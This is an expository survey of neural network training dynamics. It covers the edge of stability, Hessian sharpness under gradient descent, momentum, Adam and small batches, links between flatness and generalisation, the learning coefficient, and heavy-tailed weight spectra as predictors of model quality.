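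A fixed kernel learns a mode in time proportional to 1/λ, but these networks took time proportional to 1/√λ, so a mode with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller took about 10 times as long instead of 100 times. The two-layer linear network predicts the same rule for linear targets. Suppose the input has variance γ along some direction and the target is that input rescaled to variance 1. Their correlation is then √γ, which is the singular value s that sets the rate of learning, while the corresponding kernel eigenvalue is proportional to γ. The learning time is therefore proportional to 1/√γ, up to a logarithmic factor. The linear network has no nonlinearities, but its kernel grows during training, and in this respect it is closer to the trained networks than the fixed-kernel theory is.

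## The largest curvature of the loss and the edge of stability

Both solvable models treat training as continuous, with steps too small to matter individually. In practice, learning rates are large enough that a step can overshoot in some directions. Which directions depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along that direction. A large positive eigenvalue means a steep-sided valley, and a negative one means the loss curves downwards. Researchers call the largest eigenvalue the sharpness.

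### A few large eigenvalues and a bulk near zero

For a network with one output and a loss of half the sum of squared errors, the Hessian has two parts:

H = Σⱼ ∇f(xⱼ)∇f(xⱼ)ᵀ + Σⱼ rⱼ ∇²f(xⱼ)

The first part has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the neural tangent kernel, so it has no more nonzero eigenvalues than there are training examples. The second part shrinks as the errors rⱼ shrink. If a network has far more weights than training examples and fits the data, most of the Hessian's eigenvalues are therefore near zero at the end of training.

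Sagun and colleagues computed the full spectrum of the Hessian for small networks in 2016 and 2017 and found a dense bulk of eigenvalues near zero with a few large outliers. They also found negative eigenvalues, much smaller in magnitude than the outliers. In 2019, Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao used the Lanczos method to find the same bulk and outliers in much larger image classifiers. In classifiers, the number of outliers is often close to the number of classes, and Papyan traced them to the average gradients of the classes.

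### The limit that the learning rate sets

Near a minimum, the loss is approximately quadratic, so each gradient descent step multiplies the error along each eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, as in the two-weight example. The error shrinks as long as this multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which for positive λ means λ < 2/η.

With a learning rate η of 0.01, the limit 2/η is 200. If λ is 150, the multiplier is −0.5, so each step moves the weights to the other side of the valley and halves their distance from the bottom. If λ is 210, the multiplier is −1.1. The weights still switch sides, but their distance from the bottom grows by 10% at each step, and after 20 steps it is about 6.7 times what it was at the start. On a true quadratic this growth would continue forever. The classical rule is therefore to choose η below 2 divided by the sharpness, which guarantees that every step lowers the loss.

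### Training reaches the limit and stays there

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that neural network training routinely breaks this rule. When they used all the training examples at every step and kept the learning rate fixed, the sharpness rose to about 2/η. Gradient descent then became unstable, as the quadratic model predicts, but it did not diverge. The sharpness hovered around 2/η for much of the remaining training, while the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer stretches.

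The learning rate limits how large the sharpness can grow. When Cohen and colleagues lowered the learning rate partway through a run, which raises the limit, the sharpness immediately started to climb again and stopped only at the new value of 2/η.

No general theory explains why the sharpness rises in the first place, but the simplest possible network already shows the effect. Take one mode of the two-layer linear network, with a weight c in the first layer, a weight d in the second, and the loss ½(s − cd)². If c and d stay equal and a = cd is the mode's strength, the Hessian has the eigenvalues 3a − s and s − a:

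| Stage of training | a | Along (1, 1) | Along (1, −1) | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | about 0 | −s | s | s |
| Halfway | s/2 | s/2 | s/2 | s/2 |
| End | s | 2s | 0 | 2s |

The sharpness halves and then quadruples. In this toy network it cannot exceed 2s on the way to the solution, so training reaches the edge of stability only if η is at least 1/s.

Larger networks also show a fall followed by a rise. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 200,000 steps, with ten optimizers and learning rates from 10⁻⁷ upwards. The sharpness ended below its starting value at low learning rates, ended above it at middling ones, and followed the stability limit at high ones. They conclude that progressive sharpening, the rise towards the limit, does not always happen. But many of the low-rate runs may have stopped before the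 rise began, since their loss had barely moved. Learning rate times number of steps measures how far a run has progressed, and it was only 0.02 at the lowest rate, compared with 2,000 at a rate of 0.01.

Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, offers an accounting argument for the value 2/η. If a step has length ‖d‖ and the loss has average curvature r along it (weighted towards the start of the step), the loss changes by exactly

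ΔL = −(‖d‖²/2η)(2 − ηr)

Summing this over a run shows that the average of r, weighted by squared step length, equals 2/η − 2D/S, where D is the total fall in loss and S is the sum of the squared step lengths. Because the loss can only fall by a finite amount, this average curvature approaches 2/η if S grows without limit.

This argument shows where the curvature must settle if the steps do not die out. It does not show that training is forced to the edge from any starting point, as Litman claims. On a bowl with curvature below 2/η, the steps shrink so fast that their squared lengths have a finite sum, and the curvature never changes. The argument also does not explain why the sharpness in neural networks rises enough to keep the steps from dying out.

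### How the oscillation limits itself

A quadratic model of the loss has the same curvature everywhere, so it cannot explain why training does not diverge beyond the limit. In *Self-Stabilization* (2022), Damian, Nichani and Lee explain this using the third derivatives of the loss, which describe how the curvature changes from point to point. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis restate the mechanism in a simple form in *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026).

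The cycle starts from a point where the sharpness S is exactly 2/η. Let x be the displacement along the top eigenvector and y the amount by which S exceeds 2/η. The cycle has four stages.

1. While x is small, ordinary descent raises the sharpness by ηα per step. Here α = −∇L · ∇S measures how strongly going downhill in loss means going uphill in sharpness.
2. Once y is positive, the oscillation grows, because x changes to −(1 + ηy)x at each step.
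3. A large oscillation pushes the weights towards flatter ground. Averaged over the two sides of the valley, the loss is higher than at the bottom by ½Sx². Descent reduces this extra loss by reducing S, which adds ½x²∇S to the gradient. The sharpness now changes by η(α − βx²/2) per step, where β = ‖∇S‖².
4. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness falls. Once it drops below 2/η, the oscillation dies down, and the cycle starts again.

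With η = 0.01, α = 100 and β = 20,000, the sharpness rises by 1 per step while the size of the oscillation, x, is negligible, holds steady when x is 0.1, and falls by 3 per step when x is 0.2. The instability corrects itself because the oscillation grows fastest when the sharpness is furthest above the limit, and a large oscillation lowers the sharpness.

Damian and colleagues prove that gradient descent stays close to a path that goes downhill while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. The proof covers a limited number of steps and assumes that only one eigenvalue is near the limit. Cohen, Damian and colleagues extended the idea in 2024 with what they call central flows, differential equations for the path averaged over the oscillations. If x² has the average σ², the averaged path follows

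dθ/dt = −∇L − ½σ²∇S

Requiring the sharpness to stay constant gives σ² = 2α/β, so σ² does not have to be measured. With this value, the extra term becomes −(α/β)∇S, and the network follows the usual gradient with the sharpness-increasing part removed. The equation describes the centre of the oscillation, where the loss is lower than the loss recorded during training.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that in some other solvable cases, such as matrix factorisation and two-layer networks, the sharpness often ends noticeably below the limit of 2/η. They constructed a simple function for which they could prove that gradient descent ends with the sharpness just below 2/η, as it does in deep networks.

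### Momentum and Adam

Most practical training adds momentum, which keeps a running total of past gradients. The heavy-ball version multiplies the old total by β, adds the new gradient, and moves the weights by η times the result. This β is often 0.9 and is unrelated to the β in the self-stabilisation equations. At the edge, successive gradients along the top eigenvector point in opposite directions and partly cancel, so the total in that direction is 1/(1 + β) times the latest gradient. The sharpness can therefore rise to 2(1 + β)/η before the oscillation grows. For η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, this limit is 380, compared with 200 without momentum.

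Adam keeps a running average instead of a total, which shrinks the steps by a factor of 1 − β and raises the limit to 2(1 + β)/((1 − β)η). With β = 0.9, this is 38/η. Adam also divides the step for each weight by the root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients. If P is the diagonal matrix of these divisors, the limit applies to the largest eigenvalue of

P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2)

which is called the preconditioned sharpness. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues found in 2022 that this quantity levels off near 38/η when Adam trains on all examples at once. The ordinary sharpness can keep rising, because Adam can adjust P to compensate. Sharpness therefore means different things in networks trained by different methods.

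The predicted limits are approximate. Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with thirteen optimizers and compared the level where the sharpness settled with the predicted limit. The ratio of observed to predicted sharpness was about 0.96 for Adam, but for plain gradient descent it rose from 0.90 at the lowest learning rate to 1.62 at the highest. For AdaGrad, an older method that also scales the step for each weight, it reached 21.07.

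Lee and Lee attribute the discrepancy to the direction of the updates, which need not lie along the top eigenvector. They propose measuring the curvature along each update and dividing the curvature's effect on the loss by the improvement that the slope alone would bring. This ratio stays close to 1 at the edge for all their optimizers. But it equals 1 exactly when a step leaves the loss unchanged, so it partly restates the fact that a network at the edge improves slowly compared with what the slope alone would bring.

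### Small batches lower the sharpness

When each step uses a random batch of examples, the sharpness usually levels off below 2/η, and smaller batches give lower levels. Liao and colleagues explain this by adding noise to the self-stabilisation equations. Let σᵤ² be the variance of the gradient noise along the top eigenvector. The noise keeps the oscillation going even when the multiplier would make it shrink, and the oscillation keeps pushing the sharpness down. The two effects balance at

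S ≈ 2/η − ηβσᵤ²/(4α)

With the earlier values of η, α and β and a noise variance of 10, the sharpness settles at 195. Halving the batch size roughly doubles the variance, which lowers the level to 190.

Another quantity does settle at 2/η in plain stochastic training. For each batch, take the Hessian of the loss on that batch and compute its curvature along that batch's own gradient. The average over batches is the batch sharpness:

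BS = average of g_Bᵀ H_B g_B / ‖g_B‖²

If this curvature exceeds 2/η for a batch, a step computed from that batch overshoots so far that it raises the loss on the same examples, at least in the quadratic approximation.

Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, measured batch sharpness in small networks trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. Momentum lowered the plateau to 2(1 − β)/η with batches of up to about 16 images, but raised it to the full-batch value with large batches. For β = 0.9 the two levels differ by a factor of 19, and Andreyev and colleagues place much of practical CIFAR-10 training in the broad transition between them. The effects probably differ because noisy gradients do not cancel as alternating ones do. Each gradient stays in the running total for many steps and eventually moves the weights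 by η/(1 − β) times its own size.

| Training | Quantity that levels off | Predicted level | For η = 0.01, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples, plain gradient descent | Sharpness | 2/η | 200 |
| All examples, heavy-ball momentum | Sharpness | 2(1 + β)/η | 380 |
| All examples, Adam | Preconditioned sharpness | 2(1 + β)/((1 − β)η) | 3,800 |
| Small batches, no momentum | Batch sharpness | 2/η | 200 |
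| Small batches, heavy-ball momentum | Batch sharpness | 2(1 − β)/η | 20 |

Because a plateau alone does not prove that a network is at a stability limit, Andreyev and colleagues restarted runs from saved checkpoints with slightly riskier settings, such as a higher learning rate or a smaller batch. The loss spiked and the network then settled near the plateau for the new settings, as expected at a stability limit. However, they have not proved that exceeding the batch-sharpness level causes instability when training with momentum, and they tested only simple image tasks with squared error.

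### Language models

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, looked for the edge of stability in language models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. They examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights at each step. No simple formula based on the largest eigenvalue gives the stability limit when batches are random and the optimizer is adaptive, so they located the limit by simulation.

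One test of whether a model is at the edge of stability starts from a checkpoint and replaces the loss on each batch with its quadratic approximation around the current weights. The optimizer then runs on these approximations for 25 or 50 steps at a range of learning rates around the one used in training, with the same sequence of batches each time. A run counts as exploding if the distance from the checkpoint, weighted by Adam's divisors, reaches 100,000. The ratio q is the lowest exploding learning rate divided by the one used in training, and the model counts as being at the edge if q is between 0.9 and 1.1.

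Negative curvature would spoil this test. With η = 0.01, an eigenvalue of −10 gives a multiplier of 1.1, so the simulated weights grow without bound along that direction. Lowering the learning rate only slows this growth. Cai and colleagues therefore estimate the most negative eigenvalue and add a penalty that cancels it. In one checkpoint they examined closely, the simulations showed a sharp boundary between stable and exploding learning rates only with the penalty.

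The lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian is harder to estimate than the largest. When Cai and colleagues applied the Lanczos method to ten different batches, the top eigenvectors agreed closely, but the bottom ones were almost perpendicular. Each batch has its own directions of negative curvature, which largely average out over the whole dataset, so a single batch exaggerates how negative the lowest eigenvalue is. Their method instead multiplies a vector repeatedly by the Hessians of new batches and tests how large a penalty is needed to stop the vector from growing.

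Cai and colleagues found negative curvature throughout pretraining. After the early phase of a run, the most negative eigenvalue was typically less than a tenth the size of the largest positive one. They call this state the edge of convexity, because the loss is nearly bowl-shaped but its quadratic approximation diverges at every learning rate. The real network stays stable, so higher derivatives must prevent divergence here too. They state that the edge of convexity is always observed, but this is more accurate for runs than for single checkpoints. At the three lowest peak learning rates, 26 or 27 of the 30 checkpoints for each of the three larger model sizes met the criterion.

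The edge of stability appeared less consistently. In the same runs, 17 to 19 of the 30 checkpoints for each size were at the edge. At peak learning rates of 0.01 and above, only 12 of 90 checkpoints were, mostly because training had gone beyond it. At a peak rate of 0.04, the highest tested, the estimated stability limit on the learning rate was on average about a tenth of the rate used, and the models ended with a higher loss.

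Going beyond the estimated limit is not always harmful, though. The best peak learning rate for the 787-million-parameter model was 0.0025. Across the five runs of that model at 0.0025 or more, 44 of the 50 checkpoints were beyond the edge, so at least four of the ten checkpoints at the best rate must have been beyond it. The local limit is therefore a poor guide to the best learning rate for this model.

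Lowering the learning rate can take a model away from the edge. In runs of the smallest model with a peak rate of 0.002, cutting the rate to 60%, 45% or 30% ended the edge regime for the rest of training. After a cut to 70%, the model was back at the edge at 26 of 36 later checkpoints when the peak rate had been 0.008, at 7 when it had been 0.004, and at none when it had been 0.0005. In the full-batch image networks, by contrast, the sharpness rose after a cut until it reached the new limit.

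Small batches have a similar effect. With 512 or 1,024 sequences per batch, the smallest model spent most of training near the edge. With 256, it was near the edge only at the first few checkpoints, and from step 3,600 on, none of the tested learning rates caused an explosion. Across five text datasets, the batch size at which the edge appears had a correlation of 0.95 with the largest batch size that still gives a near-optimal final loss. That correlation comes from only five points, and Cai and colleagues changed the learning rate and two other settings along with the batch size, so the batch size alone may not be responsible.

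The simulation can also miss slow instabilities, because an error that grows by 10% per step grows only elevenfold in 25 steps. The mathematical guarantee applies to an idealised version that averages over batches, while the experiments used a single simulated path. Because rare words can dominate the top eigenvalues under Adam, Cai and colleagues used a vocabulary of only 8,192 tokens and removed about 6% of the sequences from the text on which they measured curvature.

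### Flat minima and generalisation

Many researchers have hoped that sharpness would also indicate how well a network performs on new data. The usual argument is that the loss on new data is a slightly shifted version of the training loss, and a small shift raises the loss much less at the bottom of a wide valley than at the bottom of a narrow one. Keskar and colleagues made the idea popular in 2017 by reporting that networks trained with large batches ended in sharper minima and did worse on test data.

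In the same year, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues objected that sharpness alone cannot determine generalisation, because networks that compute the same function can differ in sharpness. A single ReLU unit, for example, computes d·max(0, cx). For any positive k, multiplying c by k and dividing d by k leaves the output unchanged for every input. If the only training example is x = 1 with the answer 1, the loss is that of the toy network with s = 1, and the sharpness at any solution is c² + d². This is 2 for c = d = 1 and 100.01 for c = 10 and d = 0.1, although the two networks compute the same function and so make the same errors on new data.

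One reply is to use a measure of sharpness that rescaling doesn't change. Kwon and colleagues proposed one in 2021, called adaptive sharpness, which scales the change in each weight by the weight's size. In the toy network, this means multiplying the rows and columns of the Hessian by c and d, and the largest eigenvalue of the result is 2 at both solutions. Another reply is that training is not equally likely to reach every rescaled version. With η = 0.01, gradient descent cannot settle at c = 20 and d = 0.05, because the sharpness there is about 400, above the limit of 2/η = 200. We can therefore learn something about how a network was trained from its sharpness, even if we can't learn about the function it computes.

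At the edge of stability, a higher learning rate means lower sharpness, which can produce misleading correlations between flatness and generalisation. If higher rates happen to improve test performance in some set of runs, flatter networks will look better whether or not flatness is the cause. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 possible predictors of generalisation in over 10,000 convolutional networks and found that measures based on sharpness were among the best. But in 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested several versions of adaptive sharpness on modern image and language models, including transformers, and found that it tracked training settings such as the learning rate more closely than it tracked generalisation. In several cases, sharper models did better on data that differed from the training data.

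An experiment by Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, suggests why there may be no general rule. They trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and split each run into two copies when the sharpness first reached 2/η. They kept one copy at the edge and halved the learning rate of the other, which took it off the edge until its sharpness reached the new limit of 4/η. They then compared the copies at equal learning rate times number of steps.

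The copy trained at the edge of stability learned unusual images and deliberately mislabelled images faster, but learned typical and ambiguous images more slowly. Groups benefited if their gradients lay along the top eigenvector and stayed large. When Kwag and colleagues moved the unusual images away from the rest in random directions instead of one shared direction, most of the advantage disappeared. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, only the mislabelled images still benefited, because the gradients of correctly learned images shrank.

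Limiting the sharpness can therefore help a network learn rare but valid examples, but it can also help the network memorise errors. Which effect matters more depends on the data. The trade-off appeared with other architectures and optimizers but weakened as the number of classes grew, so it may be less important in large-scale training.

### What zero eigenvalues hide

Most Hessian eigenvalues of a large network are close to zero, and in the corresponding directions the Hessian gives little information about the shape of the loss. For example, with a single weight w, the loss w⁴ and a loss that is zero everywhere both have a second derivative of zero at w = 0. Moving w away from 0 raises the first loss but leaves the second unchanged.

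The learning coefficient, from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, distinguishes the two. It measures how quickly the set of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the loss threshold falls. If the volume of weights with a loss within ε of the minimum is proportional to ε^λ for small ε (ignoring possible logarithmic factors), the learning coefficient is λ, which here is not an eigenvalue. The loss w² is below ε when |w| < ε^(1/2), so its coefficient is 1/2. The coefficient is 1/4 for w⁴ and 0 for the flat line. Halving ε shrinks the acceptable range of w by 29% for w², by 16% for w⁴ and not at all for the flat line.

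In Watanabe's theory, a model fitted to n examples has a complexity penalty of about λ log n. With a million examples, log n is 13.8, so a direction in which the loss grows like w² adds 6.9 to the penalty, one in which it grows like w⁴ adds 3.5, and a flat one adds nothing. Counting zero eigenvalues would treat the last two directions as the same.

Rescaling a ReLU unit does not affect the learning coefficient. The toy network has a coefficient of 1/2 at both of its solutions, because one direction is quadratic and the other follows the valley of equivalent weights. For real networks, Lau and colleagues proposed a local version in 2023 that researchers can estimate by sampling. The method perturbs the trained weights w* with a noisy form of gradient descent that keeps them near their starting point, and computes

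λ̂ = (n / log n) · (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

where the loss is an average per example. The estimate is only as good as the sampler's exploration of the neighbourhood, which is hard to check with millions of weights. The theory also describes predictions averaged over many possible weights, so a lower coefficient does not guarantee that one particular trained network will make fewer errors on new data.

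## Heavy-tailed weight spectra as a predictor of model quality

Measuring a network's sharpness takes training data, and rescaling the weights can change the result without changing what the network computes. Charles Martin, a machine-learning consultant, and Michael Mahoney, a statistician at Berkeley, have looked for a measure of quality that needs only the weight matrices. In their theory, called heavy-tailed self-regularisation, training builds correlations into a layer's weights, and these correlations stretch the upper end of the layer's spectrum into a long tail. Better-trained layers should therefore have heavier tails. If this is right, anyone could judge a downloaded model without a test set.

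### The tail exponent

The procedure treats each layer separately. It computes the eigenvalues of WᵀW, chooses a cut-off λ_min, and fits a power law to the density of the eigenvalues above it:

ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α)

The power α is the tail exponent, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Doubling the threshold leaves half of the tail eigenvalues above it if α is 2, a quarter if α is 3, and an eighth if α is 4. With k eigenvalues above the cut-off, the usual estimate is

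α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min)

The standard fitting method tries many cut-offs and keeps the one whose fitted curve lies closest to the data. Averaging α over the layers then gives a single number for the model. Martin's open-source program WeightWatcher automates these steps.

*Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (Martin and Mahoney, 2019) reports exponents for nearly 10,000 layer matrices from more than 50 architectures. Of these exponents, 70–80% were between 2 and 4, 10–20% were below 2, and a few were 10 or more. The fitting method is most reliable between 2 and 4, so values outside that range are rougher estimates.

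### From noise to a heavy tail

Martin and Mahoney use the Marchenko-Pastur law as a baseline and sort weight spectra into five phases and a degenerate sixth. To produce these phases, they trained MiniAlexNet, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and varied only the batch size.

| Phase | Histogram of eigenvalues | Batch size in MiniAlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | The noise curve fits, with no outliers | 250 and above |
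| Bleeding-out | Some eigenvalues sit just above the upper edge | 100 |
| Bulk plus spikes | A few eigenvalues stand well clear of the edge | 32 |
| Bulk decay | The edge starts to blur into a tail | Below 32 |
| Heavy-tailed | A power law fits better than the noise curve | 2 |
| Rank collapse | Many eigenvalues are zero | None |

Test accuracy improved as the batches shrank from the largest sizes. Martin and Mahoney conclude that small batches often give better models because they let a network pick up finer correlations in the data.

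However, differences in how much the networks were trained could also explain the trend. For the same number of passes through the data, a network trained with batches of 2 takes 250 times as many steps as one trained with batches of 500. Training accuracy also started to fall at batch sizes above about 100, so the networks with random-like spectra had fitted their training data less well. Small batches also reduce sharpness, so flatness is another possible explanation.

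A network can perform well without a heavy-tailed weight spectrum. LeNet5, a digit classifier from 1998 that Martin and Mahoney retrained, reached 99.25% test accuracy with a layer in the bulk-plus-spikes phase. The noise curve fits that layer's eigenvalues up to about 3.5, and a few outliers reach about 25. In AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, they found a layer whose eigenvalues fit a power law with α ≈ 2.25 but don't fit any noise curve well.

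### Ranking published models

To compare whole models, Martin and Mahoney weight each layer's exponent by the logarithm (base 10) of its largest eigenvalue and average over the L layers:

α̂ = (1/L) Σ α · log λ_max

Across eight VGG image classifiers, α̂ falls from 1.84 to 0.81 as accuracy on ImageNet rises from 69.0% to 74.3%, with only one neighbouring pair out of order. For fifteen ResNets, the rank correlation between α̂ and accuracy is −0.93, where −1 would mean that the model with the lower α̂ is always more accurate.

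They examined eleven more families and counted eight as successes. In FDMobileNet, one of the three exceptions, α̂ rises with accuracy. They counted SqueezeNet as a success, although the more accurate of its two versions has the larger α̂ (2.55 against 1.56). α̂ works badly for comparing models from different families. One ResNet, one VGG and one MobileNet all score between 70.1% and 70.5%, but have α̂ values of 1.09, 1.60 and 4.19.

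α̂ combines the shape of the tail with the size of the weights, because each layer contributes α log λ_max. When λ_max is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so a heavier tail makes the model look worse. For example, a layer with λ_max = 0.1 contributes −2 if α is 2 and −4 if α is 4. Several of the ResNets have negative α̂ values. Martin and Mahoney argue that α log λ_max is roughly equal to the logarithm of the sum of squared weights, which would make α̂ close to an ordinary measure of weight size.

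In a 2021 *Nature Communications* paper, Martin, Peng and Mahoney extended the comparison to hundreds of pretrained models. They found that measures of weight size could rank well-trained models but could not reliably distinguish them from poorly trained ones. The exponents distinguished the two better. For example, OpenAI's first GPT model, which was trained on less data than GPT-2, had more layers with unusually large exponents.

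In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) recomputed the metrics for image classifiers from the 2021 study and for newer ones. The table gives each metric's rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy. The theory predicts negative correlations.

| Models | Tail exponent α | Weighted exponent α̂ | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, older weights | 0.54 | −0.87 | −0.88 |
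| Current models without dropout, excluding vision transformers | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Models with dropout before the last layer | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.42 |
| Vision transformers | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

On the older weights, α̂ predicts model quality very well, but the sum of squared weights predicts it just as well and requires no power-law fit. The plain tail exponent's correlation with quality has the wrong sign in three of the four groups.

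In a 2021 analysis of models from a public contest, Martin and Mahoney described a pattern like this as a Simpson's paradox, a trend that holds within each group but reverses when the groups are pooled. The exponents ranked models well when depth was fixed and the training settings varied, but badly when models of different depths were mixed. This could explain the correlation of 0.95 between α and accuracy among VGG models, which differ mainly in depth. It doesn't explain why the correlation for α̂ among ResNets went from −1.00 with the older weights to −0.20 with the current ones. Wilson and colleagues suggest that developers have tuned the newer weights so heavily that the earlier correlation has disappeared.

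The evidence for language models looks better. In 2023, Yang and colleagues compared 28 metrics on hundreds of transformers they trained and on 51 pretrained ones from eight families. Metrics based on the shape of the spectrum correlated with test performance more strongly than better-known alternatives did. Wilson and colleagues note that the size of the weights correlated with it in the wrong direction. A metric that works for image classifiers may therefore have to be reversed for language models.

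### Where heavy tails come from

Trained weights can have a heavy-tailed spectrum without the extreme entries found in heavy-tailed noise. Martin and Mahoney therefore use heavy-tailed random matrices only to model strongly correlated weights. They argue that training transfers correlations at every scale from the data to the weights, until no clear edge in the spectrum separates signal from noise.

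Kothapalli and colleagues showed in 2024 that heavy tails can develop without the randomness of small batches, which other theories treat as the cause. Their two-layer networks, trained on all examples at once, developed heavy tails when gradient descent or Adam took large enough steps.

Martin and Hinrichs proposed a "semi-empirical" theory called SETOL in 2025. It uses methods from statistical physics to derive α and α̂ as measures of layer quality, and in an ideal layer α is 2. The theory offers a reason why the exponent might matter, but it does not explain how training produces the tail, because it takes each layer's measured spectrum as input.

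The High-Temperature Marchenko-Pastur model, which Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney introduced in 2025, produces long tails by changing how eigenvalues interact. The eigenvalues of a random matrix repel one another, because the probability of a given spectrum contains the factor |λᵢ − λⱼ| for every pair. The model replaces this factor by

|λᵢ − λⱼ|^(κ/N)

where N is the number of eigenvalues. For a matrix with 1,000 eigenvalues, pure noise corresponds to κ = 1,000. If κ is 5, the repulsion nearly vanishes and the eigenvalues spread out. A second parameter, β, sets the scale. Far out, the density falls off as a power of λ times exp(−βλ), so the tail is long compared with the sharp edge of the noise curve but is not a true power law.

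### A free energy from the last layer

Wilson and colleagues use this model to look for a statistical reason why weight spectra should predict quality. They split the network into its last weight matrix W and the layers before it, which turn the n training examples into a feature matrix Φ. The network's outputs are ΦW, and the correct answers form a matrix Y.

Good features should make the correct answers likely even before the last layer has been trained. The marginal likelihood measures this as the probability of the labels Y given the features Φ, averaged over last layers drawn from a prior distribution. The Bayes free energy is the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, so lower values are better.

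Computing the free energy normally requires the training data. Wilson and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the loss is squared error, that the network fits every training answer exactly (ΦW = Y), and that W is the smallest matrix that does so. They also assume that the features have as many independent directions as the answers. After dropping the terms that are the same for all models trained on one dataset, they get

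F(W) = (p/2m) Tr(WᵀW) − (1/2m) ln det(WᵀW) + ½ ln(2π/p)

Here m is the number of outputs, and p (λ in their notation) is the regulariser, which sets how strongly the prior favours small weights. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, and the log-determinant is the sum of their logarithms. The first term penalises large eigenvalues and the second penalises small ones.

The value of p that minimises F is 1 divided by the mean eigenvalue. Inserting it gives

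F = ½(1 + ln 2π) + ½ ln(A/G)

where A is the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues and G is their geometric mean. The ratio A/G is never below 1, and it equals 1 only when all the eigenvalues are equal.

### Why the formula prefers lighter tails

Suppose W has 100 eigenvalues, all equal to 1. Raising one of them to 100 increases A to 1.99 but G only to 1.05, which raises the free energy by 0.32. For a large matrix whose eigenvalues follow an exact power law, the free energy exceeds its minimum by 0.04 if α is 4, by 0.10 if α is 3 and by 0.22 if α is 2.5. The excess is infinite if α is 2 or below. At the best regulariser, the formula therefore favours lighter tails, which is the opposite of the original claim about α.

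This happens because the last layer has to compensate for weak features. If the features represent every distinction among the answers equally strongly, W can treat all directions alike and the eigenvalues are equal. If one distinction is ten times weaker than the others, W must amplify it ten times as much, and the corresponding eigenvalue is 100 times larger.

The theorems about the High-Temperature Marchenko-Pastur model support the same conclusion, although their wording makes this hard to see. Wilson and colleagues define heaviness as h = κ/β and prove that it has a best value when the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero. In this model, the mean eigenvalue is h/2γ, where γ is the number of columns divided by the number of rows. So h measures the overall size of the eigenvalues and does not separately measure the shape of the tail.

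With the mean fixed, the shape of the spectrum depends on κ. The variance of the eigenvalues, divided by the square of their mean, is γ(1 + 2/κ). For a matrix with four times as many rows as columns, this is 0.75 when κ is 1 and 0.30 when κ is 10, and it approaches 0.25, the value for pure noise, as κ grows. By the second theorem, the free energy at the best h falls as κ rises, so the ideal spectrum in this family is the Marchenko-Pastur curve.

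A trained network generally can't reach this ideal, because random weights don't fit a complicated dataset. Wilson and colleagues conclude that among networks that fit the data, the free energy favours the spectrum closest to the noise curve. This may be compatible with the MiniAlexNet results, because learning moves a spectrum away from noise. A heavier tail can therefore indicate that a network has learned more, but among networks that already fit their data, a lighter tail may indicate a better model.

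### How well the free energy predicts

For current image classifiers without dropout, excluding vision transformers, the free energy of the last layer has a rank correlation of −0.71 with accuracy. None of the older metrics correlates with accuracy in the predicted direction for these models. But the free energy correlation is 0.00 for models with dropout before the last layer and 0.14 for vision transformers, so the −0.71 result depends on excluding both groups.

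The correlations for language models are −0.66 for six Pythia models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. With six models, a rank correlation must have a magnitude of about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Wilson and colleagues note that their formula for these models does not strictly allow comparisons between networks of different widths. The derivation also assumes that a model fits its training data exactly, which large language models often don't.

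They also followed the free energy during training. In two ResNet-50 runs on small images, its correlations with the test loss were 0.93 and 0.98, and the test error was lowest exactly where h reached its predicted best value. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they set the regulariser using the mean eigenvalue at the epoch with the lowest test error, which makes the formula for the best h return the value of h at that epoch. When they set the regulariser from each epoch's own weights, which requires no test data, the correlation was very poor.

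The Pythia models did not have this problem. The correlation between free energy and test loss was 0.99 for the model with 1 billion parameters and 0.97 for the one with 12 billion, and both ways of setting the regulariser worked. But the loss mostly falls during a training run, so many quantities that change steadily would correlate with it. Results varied in deeper layers, where the derivation doesn't apply. All layers of a ResNet-50 had correlations above 0.9, but in the largest Pythia model, the free energy of most query-key matrices, which help compute the attention maps, had a strong negative correlation with the test loss.

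### Matrix shape and the choice of cut-off

The Marchenko-Pastur law implies that a matrix's shape affects its spectrum even without training. In a large, square noise matrix, scaled as before, the eigenvalues of WᵀW run from 0 to 4. In a 512-by-100 noise matrix, the size of the last layer of a ResNet-18 that sorts images into 100 classes, they run from 0.31 to 2.08. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, point out that the narrower spread gives a larger fitted exponent, so an elongated layer can look badly trained when it isn't.

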